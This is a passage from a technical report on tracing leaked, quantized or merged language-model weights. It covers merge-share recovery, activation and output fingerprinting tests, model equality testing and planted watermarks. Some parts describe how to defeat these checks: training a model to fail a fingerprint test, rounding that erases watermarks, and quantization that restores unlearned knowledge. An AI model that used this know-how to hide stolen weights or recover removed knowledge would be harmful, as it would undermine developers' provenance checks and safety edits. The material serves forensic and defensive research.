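*Adapting Language-Specific LLMs to a Reasoning Model in One Day* (2025) uses DARE to merge two fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-70B. It gives DeepSeek's R1 distillation a weight of 0.2 and a density of 0.3, and a language-specific model a weight of 0.6 and a density of 1. Another setting rescales the weights to add up to 1, so the models' shares are 25% and 75%. The merge takes its tokenizer from DeepSeek's model, the smaller contributor, so the vocabulary in a GGUF header would point to the wrong main parent.

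Many merges mix their parents in proportions that vary across the model. *Darwin Family* (2026) uses a different mixing ratio for each tensor. *CrossMean* (2026) shows that many methods weight each parent by a matrix in every layer, so the proportions can vary even within one tensor. An analyst who fits one number per parent therefore gets an average that may not match the proportions used anywhere in the merge.

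### Merges that copy whole layers

Layer stacking, which mergekit calls passthrough, copies layers from different models and puts them in a new order. For example, miquliz-120b alternates groups of layers from a 16-bit copy of the leaked miqu-1-70b and another 70-billion-weight model. The model card in wolfram's *miquliz-120b-GGUF* lists the range of layers in each group. The groups total 137 layers, including complete copies of 76 of miqu's 80 layers.

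The copied layers contain much better evidence of the parents than averaged weights would, but tools that require models of equal depth can't use it. Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA doesn't decompose merges that change the number of layers. For SOLAR-10.7B, whose developer had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers, it reported the difference in depth but found no match. Its stored samples wouldn't line up anyway, because their positions depend partly on the layer number.

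An analyst can find copied layers by comparing every layer of the suspect with every layer of the candidate. For miquliz and miqu, that means 137 × 80 = 10,960 comparisons for each kind of matrix, which takes little compute if the weights are sampled. A copied layer in a Q4_K_M file should score about 0.998 against the original. If the parents share a base, corresponding layers of both will score highly, and the analyst will need the projection test to tell which parent a layer came from. The normalization gains can also help, since GGUF leaves them unrounded. In a copied layer they should match one parent exactly, whereas averaging would usually change them.

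Some merges copy individual tensors instead of layers. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes the method behind DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera. The method can merge only the tensors that differ between the parents by more than a set threshold and copy the rest unchanged from one parent. Re-derivation could still work on the copied tensors.

### What similarity scores reveal about a merge

In most other merges, PCS is high for every parent and can't rank them. *AttnDiff* reports scores of 0.9992, 0.9990 and 0.9989 for one merge against shisa-gamma-7b-v1, WizardMath-7b-1.1 and Abel-7b-002. Tang and colleagues used their layer-to-layer measure to test EvoLLM-JP-7B, a merge of the same three models, and all three parents scored between 0.800 and 0.810.

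Suppose two fine-tunes each changed their base by 2% in unrelated directions. An equal merge of the two has a PCS of about 0.9999 with each parent. The base's PCS with each parent is about 0.9998, and the parents' PCS with each other is about 0.9996. Rounding the merge and the base to 4 bits lowers their PCS with each parent by about 0.002, to 0.9979 and 0.9978. An analyst couldn't reliably use that 0.0001 difference to distinguish a quantized merge from a quantized copy of the base.

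*AttnDiff* also includes FuseLLM-7b, whose developers trained Llama-2-7b on the output probabilities of OpenLLaMA and MPT as well as its own. This training is a form of distillation, so FuseLLM-7b contains no weights from OpenLLaMA or MPT. Its PCS is 0.9997 with Llama-2-7b but only 0.02 and 0.00 with the other two.

To infer which of two related models came first, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026, *Witness Overlap*) compare the pair with a third model from the same family, the witness. They measure the cosine of the angle between the directions from one model in the pair to the other two models, then repeat the measurement from the other model in the pair. Separate fine-tunes move away from their base in nearly perpendicular directions, so the cosine measured from the base is close to 0. The cosine measured from a fine-tune is higher because the directions to its base and to a sibling both undo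 that fine-tune's own changes. The model with the lower cosine is probably the parent.

Li and colleagues merged pairs of fine-tunes using TIES and SLERP. When they averaged across all eligible witnesses, the test placed the merge below the base in 97.5% to 100% of cases, but it didn't identify the two fine-tunes.

The test's result depends on the choice of witness. Take an equal merge of two fine-tunes whose changes are the same size. By a simple calculation, if the witness is an unrelated sibling, the cosine is about 0 measured from the base and 0.58 measured from the merge, so the test correctly identifies the base as the parent. If the witness is one of the merged parents, the cosines are 0.71 and 0, and the test would wrongly identify the merge as the parent of its base.

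Li and colleagues also tested quantization, separately from merging. After rounding every model to 8 bits, they put all 37 parent-child pairs in the right order using all witnesses. Neither they nor Tang and colleagues report testing a model that was merged and then quantized.

### Recovering the proportions

Bin Adil and Aamir's method goes further and estimates how much each parent contributed. Since modelDNA samples the same positions in every model, a linear merge's samples are the same mixture of its parents' samples. The tool could therefore look for shares α that make the following equation as accurate as possible:

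S ≈ α₀B + α₁W₁ + α₂W₂

Fitting a merged model's weights as a weighted average of its parents' weights has returned noise in practice because the parents are nearly parallel, with cosines of 0.99 or higher. Suppose a base has weights (5.00, 3.00, 4.00) and its two fine-tuned descendants, the parents of the merge, have weights (5.10, 3.00, 4.00) and (5.00, 3.10, 4.00). A 70/30 merge is (5.07, 3.03, 4.00), and a 50/50 merge is (5.05, 3.05, 4.00). The two merges differ by only 0.4% of their length, so almost any split appears to fit.

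The solution is to require the shares to add up to 1. Replacing α₀ with 1 − α₁ − α₂ gives:

S − B ≈ α₁(W₁ − B) + α₂(W₂ − B)

The large part that all the models have in common disappears. In the example, the 70/30 merge leaves (0.07, 0.03, 0) and the 50/50 merge leaves (0.05, 0.05, 0). The difference between these two vectors is 37% as long as the first. Each parent's change is 0.10, so dividing the first vector by 0.10 gives the parents' shares, 0.7 and 0.3. The constraint also covers task arithmetic if the base is among the candidates, because the base then takes the remaining share.

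The reconstructed model will have a high cosine similarity with the suspect whatever the split, so Bin Adil and Aamir use the gain to decide whether the suspect is a merge. The gain is the fraction of the best single candidate's error that the mixture removes. It is nearly 1 for an exact merge and about 0.4 for a merge that was trained further. A sibling that isn't a merge scores around 0.25, so the tool reports a merge only if the gain is at least 0.30.

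If the gain uses squared errors, a simple calculation also gives 0.25. Suppose the suspect and two candidates are separate fine-tunes whose changes are orthogonal and have length 1. The squared distance from the suspect is 2 to either candidate and 1.5 to their midpoint, a reduction of a quarter.

### Three merges with published recipes

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the method on three models whose history was public.

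NeuralPipe-7B-slerp is a SLERP merge of two Mistral fine-tunes in which each parent's share varies by layer. Its author published opposite share curves for the attention and feed-forward matrices. The tool recovered the attention curve with a correlation of 0.999 and a maximum error of 0.048, and the feed-forward curve with a correlation of 0.970. The clearest feed-forward error was in the first layer, where the parents were almost identical, so no method could determine their shares.

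Fitting all the layers together gave shares of 0.644 and 0.356 and a gain of 0.78, although both published curves average 0.5 across the layers. The fitted shares are probably uneven because layers where the parents differ more have more influence on the fit. Reporting only the overall shares would misrepresent the recipe.

Monarch-7B combines three related fine-tunes using DARE and TIES, with published weights of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, all within 0.011 of the published values. But it did not certify a merge, because the gain was only 0.219. DARE had added noise about as large as the parents' changes, and no mixture of the parents could account for that noise.

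AlphaMonarch-7B descends from Monarch-7B. Given Monarch and two unrelated decoys, the tool assigned a share of 1.000 to Monarch and nearly 0 to the decoys, and correctly reported a single parent.

### Why the fit can mislead

The AlphaMonarch test also shows that an incomplete candidate list can produce a misleading share. When Bin Adil and Aamir supplied AlphaMonarch's more distant ancestors but left out Monarch, the fit gave one of those ancestors a share of 0.44. The gain was too low for the tool to report a merge, but the share could be mistaken for part of the merge recipe.

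Published lineage data may not fill such gaps. MoTHer, a method for reconstructing model family trees, and *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) both use trees in which each model has one parent. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) keeps only the most downloaded parent of each merge, to avoid counting the merge several times. An analyst who took candidates from such a dataset could miss the other parents. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* suits merges better because it looks for the smallest set of candidates that contains all the true sources with a chosen probability, though it doesn't estimate each source's share of the merge.

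Correlated parents' shares are also hard to separate. Li and colleagues measured 1,542 combinations of a base and two fine-tunes and found a median cosine of 0.0006 between the fine-tunes' changes, as expected for separate training runs. But two Gemma fine-tunes from INSAIT, a Bulgarian research institute, scored 0.58, and three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-0.5B from different accounts scored at least 0.9999. If someone merged two of those three, an analyst could estimate their combined share but not how it was split. modelDNA issues a warning when the correlation exceeds 0.95, as it did for two of Monarch's parents (0.987).

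Further training changes a merged model in a way that no mixture of its parents can explain. The estimated shares may still be about right if the new change is unrelated to the parents' changes, but the gain falls and the model becomes hard to distinguish from an ordinary sibling.

Quantization should have a similar effect. The following estimates are for an equal merge of two unrelated 2% fine-tunes, using the rounding errors given earlier, half a million sampled weights and a gain based on squared errors:

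| Format of the merged file | Rounding error | Expected gain | Uncertainty in each share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 0.5% | 0.89 | 0.0002 |
| Q6_K | 2% | 0.33 | 0.001 |
| Q4_K_M | 6.3% | 0.05 | 0.003 |

These calculations suggest that an analyst could recover the proportions from a 4-bit file, but modelDNA wouldn't report a merge. The uncertainty would be larger, up to 0.018 for the 4-bit file, if rounding errors within a block were correlated. Bin Adil and Aamir report no test on a quantized merge, so the estimates need checking against real files.

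### Merging a public model with an unreleased one

For a leak, the important case is a merge in which one parent is public and the other is the private model. The derivation below is a calculation, not a published result. Call the public parent K, the unreleased parent U and their merge M. If U's share is λ, then:

- M = (1 − λ)K + λU
- M − K = λ(U − K)
- U = K + (M − K)/λ

The analyst has M and K, so can calculate M − K, which gives the direction from the public model to the private one. But the distance to U depends on λ, which is unknown. If a weight is 0.40 in K and 0.43 in M, its value in U is 0.46 if U's share of the merge was a half, 0.52 if it was a quarter and 0.70 if it was a tenth.

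Every value of λ gives a complete set of weights for U that is consistent with the merge. Very small values are implausible because they would make U too different from K to belong to the same family. If λ = 1, M is itself the unreleased model. The weights alone therefore can't show that a merge took place, because fine-tuning K could have produced the same file.

A common base can help if K is itself a fine-tune of it. Let Δ_K and Δ_U be the two parents' changes from the base B. The analyst projects M − B onto Δ_K:

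t = (M − B)·Δ_K / |Δ_K|² = (1 − λ) + λρ|Δ_U| / |Δ_K|

Here ρ is the cosine between the two changes. If the changes are unrelated, ρ is about 0 and t is about K's share, so the analyst can work out λ. If they are related, the estimate can be badly wrong. For example, if the changes are equal in size, the true λ is 0.3 and ρ is 0.58, the value Li and colleagues found for the Gemma pair, then t is 0.874. The analyst would estimate λ at 0.13.

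The calculation also assumes that the shares add up to 1. In a task-arithmetic merge they don't have to, so t would give K's multiplier but no information about U's.

This approach fails if K is the base, because Δ_K is then 0. People do merge models with their descendants. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) combines a robot-control model with the vision-language model it was adapted from, to restore abilities lost in the adaptation. If only the vision-language model were public, a merge like this would look like a version of the private model that had changed less from its base, and the weights alone wouldn't be enough to determine how much less.

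Quantization makes it much harder to recover U. If the suspect file contains M + e, where e is the rounding error, subtracting K's contribution and dividing by λ gives U + e/λ. The smaller the private model's share, the more the division amplifies the error. The table assumes that the analyst somehow knows λ and that both parents differ from the base by 2% in unrelated directions:

| Share of the unreleased parent | Error in recovered U, from Q8_0 | Error in recovered U, from Q4_K_M | Cosine between the Q4_K_M file's change and U's |
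|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 13% | 0.15 |
| 0.25 | 2% | 25% | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 63% | 0.03 |

The public parent K differs from the private model U by only about 2.8%, so K unchanged approximates U better than subtraction from a 4-bit merge does. Subtraction improves on K only when the merged file is more precise and U makes up a fairly large share of the merge.

The developer of U is in a better position because it doesn't have to reconstruct anything. It can compare the suspect's change from the base with its own model's change, which gives the cosines in the last column. With half a million samples, this score varies randomly by about 0.0014, so even a 10% share should stand out. The developer would have to score other fine-tunes of the same base for comparison, and a match could also come from a model derived from U.

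If a private model leaked only in quantized form, an analyst might be able to work out its share of a merge. Suppose someone dequantizes a 4-bit leak and merges it with a public model in 16 bits. The analyst can then try different values of λ in the formula for U. At the correct value, the public model's contribution cancels, and the weights in each block of 32 should cluster around at most sixteen values. Any other value leaves part of the public model in the result, which blurs the clusters. Recipes often use round numbers such as 0.5 or 0.3, so a few attempts may be enough. The test would probably fail if someone had quantized the merge to 4 bits again, because the new rounding error would hide the clusters.

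## Evidence from running the degraded copy

To compare weights, an analyst needs to have the candidate model's weights, read the suspect model's weights, and line the two up. If any of that is impossible, the analyst can run the suspect model and compare its computations with a candidate's. Some tests compare activations, the numbers that pass between layers while a model processes text, and others compare only the models' answers.

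Rounding should disturb these comparisons only slightly, since a quantized copy is useful only if it behaves much like its source. Q4_K, for example, changes each matrix by about 8%. If the errors are random, they change the matrix's output by about the same amount, or by less if the input lies in a direction that the matrix amplifies. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the hidden state. If that output is a fifth as long as the hidden state, an 8% error in it moves the state by 1.6%. By this rough calculation, independent errors from 32 layers would move the state by about 9% in total, provided that later layers don't amplify earlier errors.

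Quantization also changes a model's output text little. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) cites a finding by Cai and colleagues that classifiers built on the older language models BERT and GPT-2 do little better than chance at telling a quantized model's output from the original's.

### REEF and centered kernel alignment

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, compare activations as follows:

1. They give both models the same 200 statements from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly.
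2. They record the hidden state of each statement's last token (a word or part of one) at layer 18.
3. For each model, they calculate the dot product of every pair of hidden states. This gives a 200 × 200 table that describes how similarly the model treats any two statements.
4. They centre both tables, so that every row and column averages zero, and take the cosine between them.

The result is called centered kernel alignment, or CKA. If K and L are the two centred tables:

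CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The tables are the same size even if the models have different widths. Like the matrix products in ICS, they don't depend on the order of a model's internal positions.

With Llama-2-7b as the source, CKA averaged 0.997 for derived models, including a 4-bit copy, and 0.222 for unrelated ones. CKA stayed high after pruning removed up to 90% of the weights. The merged model EvoLLM-JP-7B scored between 0.94 and 0.96 against its three parents.

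### Why unrelated models can score highly

Tang and colleagues challenged these results in October 2026. They calculated CKA between pairs of random activations (200 inputs by 8,192 positions) and got 0.976.

The high score comes from the diagonals of the tables. The dot product of a random state with itself is about 8,192, whereas the product of two different states is typically about 90 in magnitude. Both tables therefore have the same large diagonal and small values elsewhere, so the cosine between them is high. For random states of width d and n inputs, the score is about d / (d + n), which is 0.976 here. An unbiased version of the formula, which sets the diagonals to zero, reduced the score to 0.001.

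This bias accounts for only a small part of the problem in real models. Tang and colleagues applied the correction to the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models. The average score fell from 0.718 to 0.646 for unrelated pairs and from 0.843 to 0.801 for related pairs. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B still scored higher with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B (0.685) than with its own instruction-tuned version (0.674).

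The models' shared architecture doesn't fully explain the remaining similarity either. After the correction, the seven base models had an average similarity of 0.69 with one another, which fell to 0.46 when the researchers replaced all the trained weights with random ones. They suggest that models trained on similar text for similar purposes learn similar internal representations. If so, a high score partly reflects common training data, which isn't evidence of copying.

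Unrelated pairs averaged 0.222 at layer 18 in Zhang and colleagues' paper and 0.728 in the larger experiment described below, which used the same layer and 200 inputs from the same dataset. Zhang and colleagues had a single source model and a few older comparison models, which may explain some of the gap. Preprocessing may explain more, because rescaling each position before the calculation changes which positions dominate the dot products. An analyst therefore can't take a threshold from either paper and should score unrelated models with the same software and inputs as the suspect.

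### How hidden states change from layer to layer

Tang and colleagues' own method, TrFP, measures how much each layer changes the hidden state. Write h₀ for the state before the first layer and hₗ for the state after *l* layers. For each input and each layer, the method calculates three numbers:

- **Relative update:** ρₗ = |hₗ₊₁ − hₗ| / |hₗ|
- **Change in the update:** δₗ = ρₗ − ρₗ₋₁
- **Distance from the start:** eₗ = |hₗ₊₁ − h₀|

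If a state has length 50 and the next layer moves it by 10, the relative update is 0.2. If the previous layer's relative update was 0.15, the change between the two layers is 0.05.

The method then subtracts each layer's average over all the inputs and rescales the three numbers to a similar range. The results describe which inputs each layer changes more or less than usual. For each input and layer, the method computes the cosine between the two models' sets of three numbers, and the score is the average of these cosines. If one model has more layers, the method compares layers at the same relative depth. Reordering a model's internal positions has no effect because the method uses only lengths.

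The main experiment covered 56 models in seven families of eight. Each family included base, instruction-tuned, fine-tuned, merged, distilled and GPTQ-quantized models. The base and instruction-tuned versions served as sources, which gave 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. Tang and colleagues called a pair related if it scored at least 0.5.

| Method | Average, related pairs | Average, unrelated pairs | Unrelated pairs scoring below 0.5 |
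|---|---|---|---|
| REEF | 0.889 | 0.728 | 0% |
| CREF | 0.898 | 0.692 | 2.1% |
| AttnDiff | 0.988 | 0.751 | 28.6% |
| TrFP | 0.887 | 0.248 | 100% |

CREF measures how activations respond to sets of prompts about particular concepts, and AttnDiff compares attention patterns on pairs of conflicting prompts. Both use CKA. All four methods scored every related pair above 0.5, but only TrFP separated related from unrelated pairs at that threshold.

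Tang and colleagues also published scores for individual quantized and merged models:

| Suspect | REEF score with source | TrFP score with source |
|---|---|---|
| GPTQ copy of Falcon3-7B | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| GPTQ copy of OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| GPTQ copy of Qwen3-1.7B | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| EvoLLM-JP-7B, against each of its three parents | 0.89 to 0.93 | 0.80 to 0.81 |

Under REEF, the GPTQ copy of Qwen3-1.7B scored about the same as an average unrelated pair. TrFP's lowest score in the table, 0.80, was far above its average for unrelated pairs. ICS, which compares weights, gave the GPTQ copy of OLMo-2-7B only 0.007.

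TrFP perfectly separated only families, because the experiment counted a model derived from either version as related to both. It is poor at telling versions apart. Llemma-7B, which had 700 billion tokens of further training, scored 0.9995 against Llama-2-7b, higher than any GPTQ copy scored against its own source.

The score also seems to depend on something besides lineage. The pruned model Sheared-Llama-2.7B scored 0.910 against Llama-2-7b, but a fine-tune of it scored 0.9996. REEF showed a similar jump, from 0.67 to 0.999. A descendant should not be so much closer to the original than its own parent is. The models' tokenizers may have prepared the inputs differently, for example by adding or omitting a start-of-text marker. An analyst comparing a GGUF file with a safetensors model should check that both receive identical tokens.

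The distilled models in this experiment also differ from those described earlier, which start from fresh weights. Of the 84 related pairs that PCS could score, 14 involved distilled models, and PCS missed only 7 pairs overall. At least half of the pairs involving distilled models therefore shared a substantial part of their weights, so the experiment gives little evidence about distillation into a new model.

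Someone who expects a TrFP test could train a model to fail it. Tang and colleagues tried this on Falcon3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B. Scores on the attacker's own inputs fell towards −1, but scores on the developer's private inputs stayed above 0.5 throughout the 1,000 training steps. More aggressive training damaged the models more than it lowered the score.

A developer could use this method without handing over its weights. For a 32-layer model and 200 inputs, the fingerprint is 32 × 200 × 3 = 19,200 numbers, or about 77 kilobytes. An examiner with the fingerprint and the private inputs could run the leaked file and calculate the score. As with re-derivation, a hash published before the leak would show that the developer hadn't made the fingerprint from the leaked file.

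Other methods use the model's gradients, which measure how an output would change if the weights changed. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (Wu, Zhao and Wang, 2025) feeds noise through each weight matrix and summarises the gradients with statistics such as their mean, standard deviation and length. The method sorted 58 models into five families with 94% accuracy. But under the paper's formula, the gradient has the same length as the noise vector whatever the weights are, so part of the fingerprint reflects the shape of the matrix, which an analyst can read from the header. The tool also expects safetensors files.

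### Lineage tests that use only the answers

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* measures how often two models choose the same next token and compares that rate with the rate for unrelated models. Across more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion weights, 90% to 95% of the models the test identified as derived were correctly identified, and it found 80% to 90% of all the derived models. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) argues that tests based on similar outputs are not always reliable.

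Newer tests choose their questions more carefully. Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026), in *Beyond QA Matching*, who are not the group behind HuRef, present a method called BReF. It uses the probabilities that a model assigns to the answers A, B, C and D:

1. The analyst asks 971 multiple-choice questions, each in its original wording and with 13 small edits, such as an extra space or brackets around the option letters.
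2. For each edit and option, the analyst takes the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. If an edit raises the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.60, the value is log 1.2, or 0.18.
3. The analyst keeps the 25 questions on which both models react most strongly to the edits.
4. The score is the cosine between the two models' reactions to those questions, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

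The method ranked the documented parent first for all 22 suspects, six of which were quantized copies. The 19 candidate parents included siblings and ancestors of the suspects, so this is evidence that the method can identify a model's version as well as its family. In the same test, REEF ranked the parent first for 15 suspects and among the top three for 21. It also scored a true parent above a model from another family about 97% of the time. REEF can therefore be useful for ranking candidates, even though a fixed threshold of 0.5 fails.

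Six quantized copies are a small sample. A method with a true success rate of only 61% would get all six right about 5% of the time. The perfect result also depends on the settings. With 100 questions instead of 25, the method ranked the true parent first in 19 cases, and changing the order of the answer options reduced the perfect score to between 18 and 20. All the errors from reordering were in the Qwen family, which had the most closely related candidates. The benchmark didn't cover merges with several parents.

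*Stemma* needs only text from the suspect model, but it also needs probabilities from the source model. It starts with 3,000 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and keeps 40 that the source model answers incorrectly. Correct answers are less informative because unrelated models tend to share them. The source must also give the same wrong answer when the options are reordered, and prefer it by a wide margin. The margin should keep rounding from changing the answer, which is most likely when the top two options are nearly tied. The method also favours wrong answers that an unrelated model rarely gives.

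In one example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct agreed with its base on 39 of the 40 chosen questions, while the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B agreed on 10. On 40 random questions, they agreed on 32 and 21, respectively. Across 770 pairs, Stemma identified 87.8% of the related ones at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated ones. The 87.8% figure combines results for quantized copies, fine-tunes, merges and distilled models.

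The older next-token test identified only 19.4% of the related pairs at the same 1% false-alarm rate, mainly because the experiment gave base models plain text but put questions to chat models through their chat templates. When every model received plain text, the older test ranked pairs better overall than Stemma did, though Stemma still found more related pairs at the 1% rate. An analyst can give a leaked model plain text, but may not be able to do the same with the other model if it is available only through a company's API.

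*RAFP* (Tsai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) searches for strings of unlikely tokens to which a model gives one fixed response. This leaves the model unchanged, whereas a trigger-based mark requires the developer to train the response into it. The developer can publish hashes of the prompts and responses before releasing the model, and later reveal one pair to support a claim. The hashes prevent the developer from making up prompts afterwards to fit a suspect model.

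Tsai and colleagues say that the responses survive quantization, but their mathematical argument covers only fine-tuning. They argue that ordinary training data rarely contains such strings, so training has little effect on the responses. This doesn't apply to rounding, which changes the weights regardless of which inputs use them. For quantized copies, they rely on experiments and on optimising each prompt on several altered versions of the model, to find prompts that tolerate small changes.

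### Tests of whether two systems are identical

Some output tests ask whether two systems produce exactly the same distribution of answers. Their main use is to check whether a company that hosts an open model is running the published version. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect about ten continuations of each of 25 prompts from both systems. For any two continuations of the same prompt, they count the positions at which the tokens match. The distance between the systems is:

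average matches within the reference + average matches within the suspect − 2 × average matches between them

If two continuations from the same system match at 12 positions on average and two from different systems match at 10, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4. Gao and colleagues repeat the calculation with both samples drawn from the reference to measure how large a distance chance alone produces.

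The equality test is designed to reject quantized copies. Across several kinds of change, including 8-bit and 4-bit quantization, it detected the difference in a median of 77.4% of trials. It also detected most light fine-tunes after 42 training steps. So a leaked 4-bit file that the test rejects may still be a copy of the candidate, because the result doesn't show whether rounding, fine-tuning or a different origin caused the rejection.

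This sensitivity is consistent with the poor results of the classifiers mentioned earlier, because a single passage contains very little evidence of rounding, while an equality test combines evidence from hundreds.

In a survey of companies hosting Llama models in summer 2024, the test rejected 11 of 31 services as matches for Meta's weights. The output of some services differed more from that of Meta's weights than an entirely different model's would have. Hosting software also affects output, so a large difference doesn't rule out shared weights.

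*DiFR* (2025) describes a similar test by Zhu and colleagues. The test takes one answer per prompt from the suspect and typically 100 from a reference model, then ranks the suspect's answer among them. If the two systems are the same, every rank is equally likely.

The measured distance between two models' outputs is more useful for tracing lineage than the test's verdict on whether the models differ. Gao and colleagues compared 13 models and found that models in the same family wrote more similar text than models of the same size. Zeng, Chen and Wu ranked candidate parents by this distance, and the correct parent came first for 14 of 22 suspects.

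An analyst who has the candidate's weights could also quantize them to the suspect's format and use that copy as the reference. A test that rejected a match between the copy and the suspect would then count against the candidate, although with a large enough sample it might also reject because of harmless differences, such as a different imatrix. There seems to be no published test of this method on a leaked model.

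### Where running the model helps most

These tests add little for an ordinary GGUF file with a known public parent, because PCS separates copies from unrelated models by a much wider margin than any of the activation scores do.

Tests that run the model are more useful for packed formats such as GPTQ that a tool can't read, and for models whose weights someone has deliberately reordered. When Tang and colleagues shuffled the internal positions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, PCS fell below 0.1, while REEF and TrFP stayed above 0.99.

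Output tests are the only option if the suspected source is a closed model that outsiders can reach only through an API. Stemma assumes the reverse, that the investigator holds the source model and questions the suspect through an API. But an outsider could select the 40 questions using the leaked file, which provides the necessary probabilities, and put them to the developer's API. The developer may have updated the model since the leak, and hidden instructions or filters may alter its answers. Stemma coped well with changes of that kind, including added instructions and retrieved documents, but those tests used public models.

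A match through an API would not prove that the leaked file contains the developer's weights, because a model distilled from the API's answers could also match. REEF has the same limitation: it gave FuseLLM-7b scores of 0.67 with OpenLLaMA and 0.62 with MPT, although FuseLLM-7b only learned from their outputs. Zhang and colleagues count this as a success because they wanted to find every model that contributed. In a leak investigation, the same result could lead an analyst to accuse someone of stealing weights when they had only trained on the model's outputs. Ruling out distillation requires a comparison with the developer's own weights.

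## Watermarks and planted fingerprints after quantization and merging

The tests described so far rely on unintended resemblances. A developer can also prepare for a leak by planting a mark in the model. The mark can be a pattern in the weights, which the developer detects by examining the file, or a trained response to a secret prompt, which the developer detects by running the model.

### How developers plant marks

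A developer can mark a model by slightly raising or lowering certain weights, using a secret key to choose the weights and the direction of each change. Without the key, the changes look like the ordinary irregularity of trained weights. To check a suspect file, the developer subtracts the unmarked original and tests whether the remaining differences follow the pattern set by the key.

A developer plants a response by fine-tuning the model on examples that pair a secret prompt, or trigger, with a fixed reply. *CTCC* (2025) proposes one such method and compares it with two older ones, Instructional Fingerprinting (IF) and HashChain. IF builds its triggers from rare tokens. HashChain uses a cryptographic hash to assign an unrelated answer to each of ten ordinary questions. CTCC spreads the trigger over two messages that contradict each other. For example, a user might first say that they don't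 like drinking water, then that they drank three bottles today. CTCC's training data also includes pairs of consistent messages, so that the model learns to answer those normally.

*EverTracer* identifies a model by texts it has memorised, not by a fixed reply. The developer fine-tunes the model on 100 news texts until it has memorised them, and trains a second model on 1,000 similar texts for comparison. To test a suspect, the developer rewords each of the 100 texts several times and measures the average fall in log-probability, which is larger for memorised texts. A text's score is the fall in the suspect minus the fall in the comparison model, so falls of 12 and 5 give a score of 7. The developer sets the threshold so that at most 5% of texts the model never saw score above it. The test requires the probability of each token, which anyone with the leaked file can calculate.

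RAFP, by Tsai and colleagues, searches for strings to which the model gives a fixed response. It leaves the weights unchanged, as does a similar method called ProFlingo. Their prompts are therefore not planted marks, but they are a useful comparison because they also have to work after the weights are rounded.

### A different mark for each customer

If each customer's copy has its own mark, the mark can identify the leaked copy as well as the model. The developer can generate a weight pattern from a different key for each customer, or train each copy on different secret prompts. When a file appears online, the developer tests it for every customer's mark.

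Marking each copy separately is practical for small models. Each fine-tuning run in *EverTracer* took less than 30 minutes and used about 16 GB of graphics memory on models of 7 to 8 billion weights, so marking 1,000 copies would take at most about 500 hours on one graphics card.

An unaltered leak is easier still to trace, because each customer's file has a different hash. Re-derivation could work on a quantized leak, with the developer quantizing each customer's copy using the suspect's settings and seeing which one matches. Suppose a weight pattern moves every weight by 0.1% of a typical weight's size. Neighbouring values in a Q4_K_M file are about 22% of a typical weight apart, so roughly one quantized weight in 220 would change, which is enough to change the hash of nearly every large matrix.

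Testing many marks increases the risk of accusing the wrong customer. If each test has a 1% chance of a false match, a search through 1,000 customers will produce about ten false matches. The developer needs a much stricter threshold for this search than for a test of one suspected customer.

Even a correct match identifies only the copy that leaked, not who leaked it. Mistral said the leaked miqu-1-70b file was watermarked, for example, but a watermark can't show whether an employee, an intruder or a hosting company took a customer's file. A developer can narrow this down by giving the hosting company a separately marked copy. If someone steals the model before the developer marks it, the file won't have a watermark.

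### How rounding can erase a small change

Marks are often small because large changes could harm the model, but rounding can remove small changes completely. In the toy block from the first section, for example, a mark that moved each weight by 0.005 would leave all four codes unchanged at the same scale, so the quantized file would be the same with or without the mark.

*Watermarking LLMs with Weight Quantization* (2023) uses this effect deliberately. The marked model produces the watermark for any prompt, but only at full precision. The method looks for weight changes that rounding to 8 bits removes, so the 8-bit copy behaves normally. The aim is to make users run the 8-bit version, but a leaked 8-bit copy would have no mark.

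Research on unlearning, which means training a model to lose specific knowledge, provides stronger evidence that rounding can undo an edit. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested unlearning methods that try to preserve the model's other abilities. The models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, but 83% after 4-bit rounding.

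For one method, the headline figures for text from the Harry Potter books are 13% before 4-bit rounding and 89% after, but they use different baselines. The original model scored 99.8 on reproducing the books and the unlearned model scored 13.0, or 13% of the original's score. After 4-bit rounding, the unlearned model scored 75.6, which is 89% of the 85.3 scored by a 4-bit copy of the original but only 76% of the full-precision original's score. A model that had never trained on the books scored about 14 at either precision, so the rise to 75.6 reflects recovered text. Dividing all the recall and question-answering scores in the main results by the original's score at the same precision gives averages of about 23% and 86%, close to the published averages.

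Rounding to 8 bits had almost no effect on unlearning. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference from 4-bit rounding to the gap between neighbouring values. If the largest weight is 200, their rounding rule leaves gaps of 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. Unlearning usually uses very low learning rates, so most weights change too little to round to a different 4-bit value. Two more elaborate 4-bit methods, GPTQ and AWQ, gave results similar to 4-bit rounding on a set of news articles.

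The researchers also tried larger edits, raising the learning rate but changing only the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. Scores for reproducing the books then stayed at about 16 or below after 4-bit rounding, compared with 18 to 76 with the smaller edits. In one case, the larger edit ruined the model's scores for truthfulness and factual knowledge. Developers who plant marks face the same trade-off. A mark in *EverTracer* lowered Mistral's average over 16 benchmarks from 0.590 to 0.546, although a mark made from different texts lowered it less.

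### Weight patterns spread over many weights

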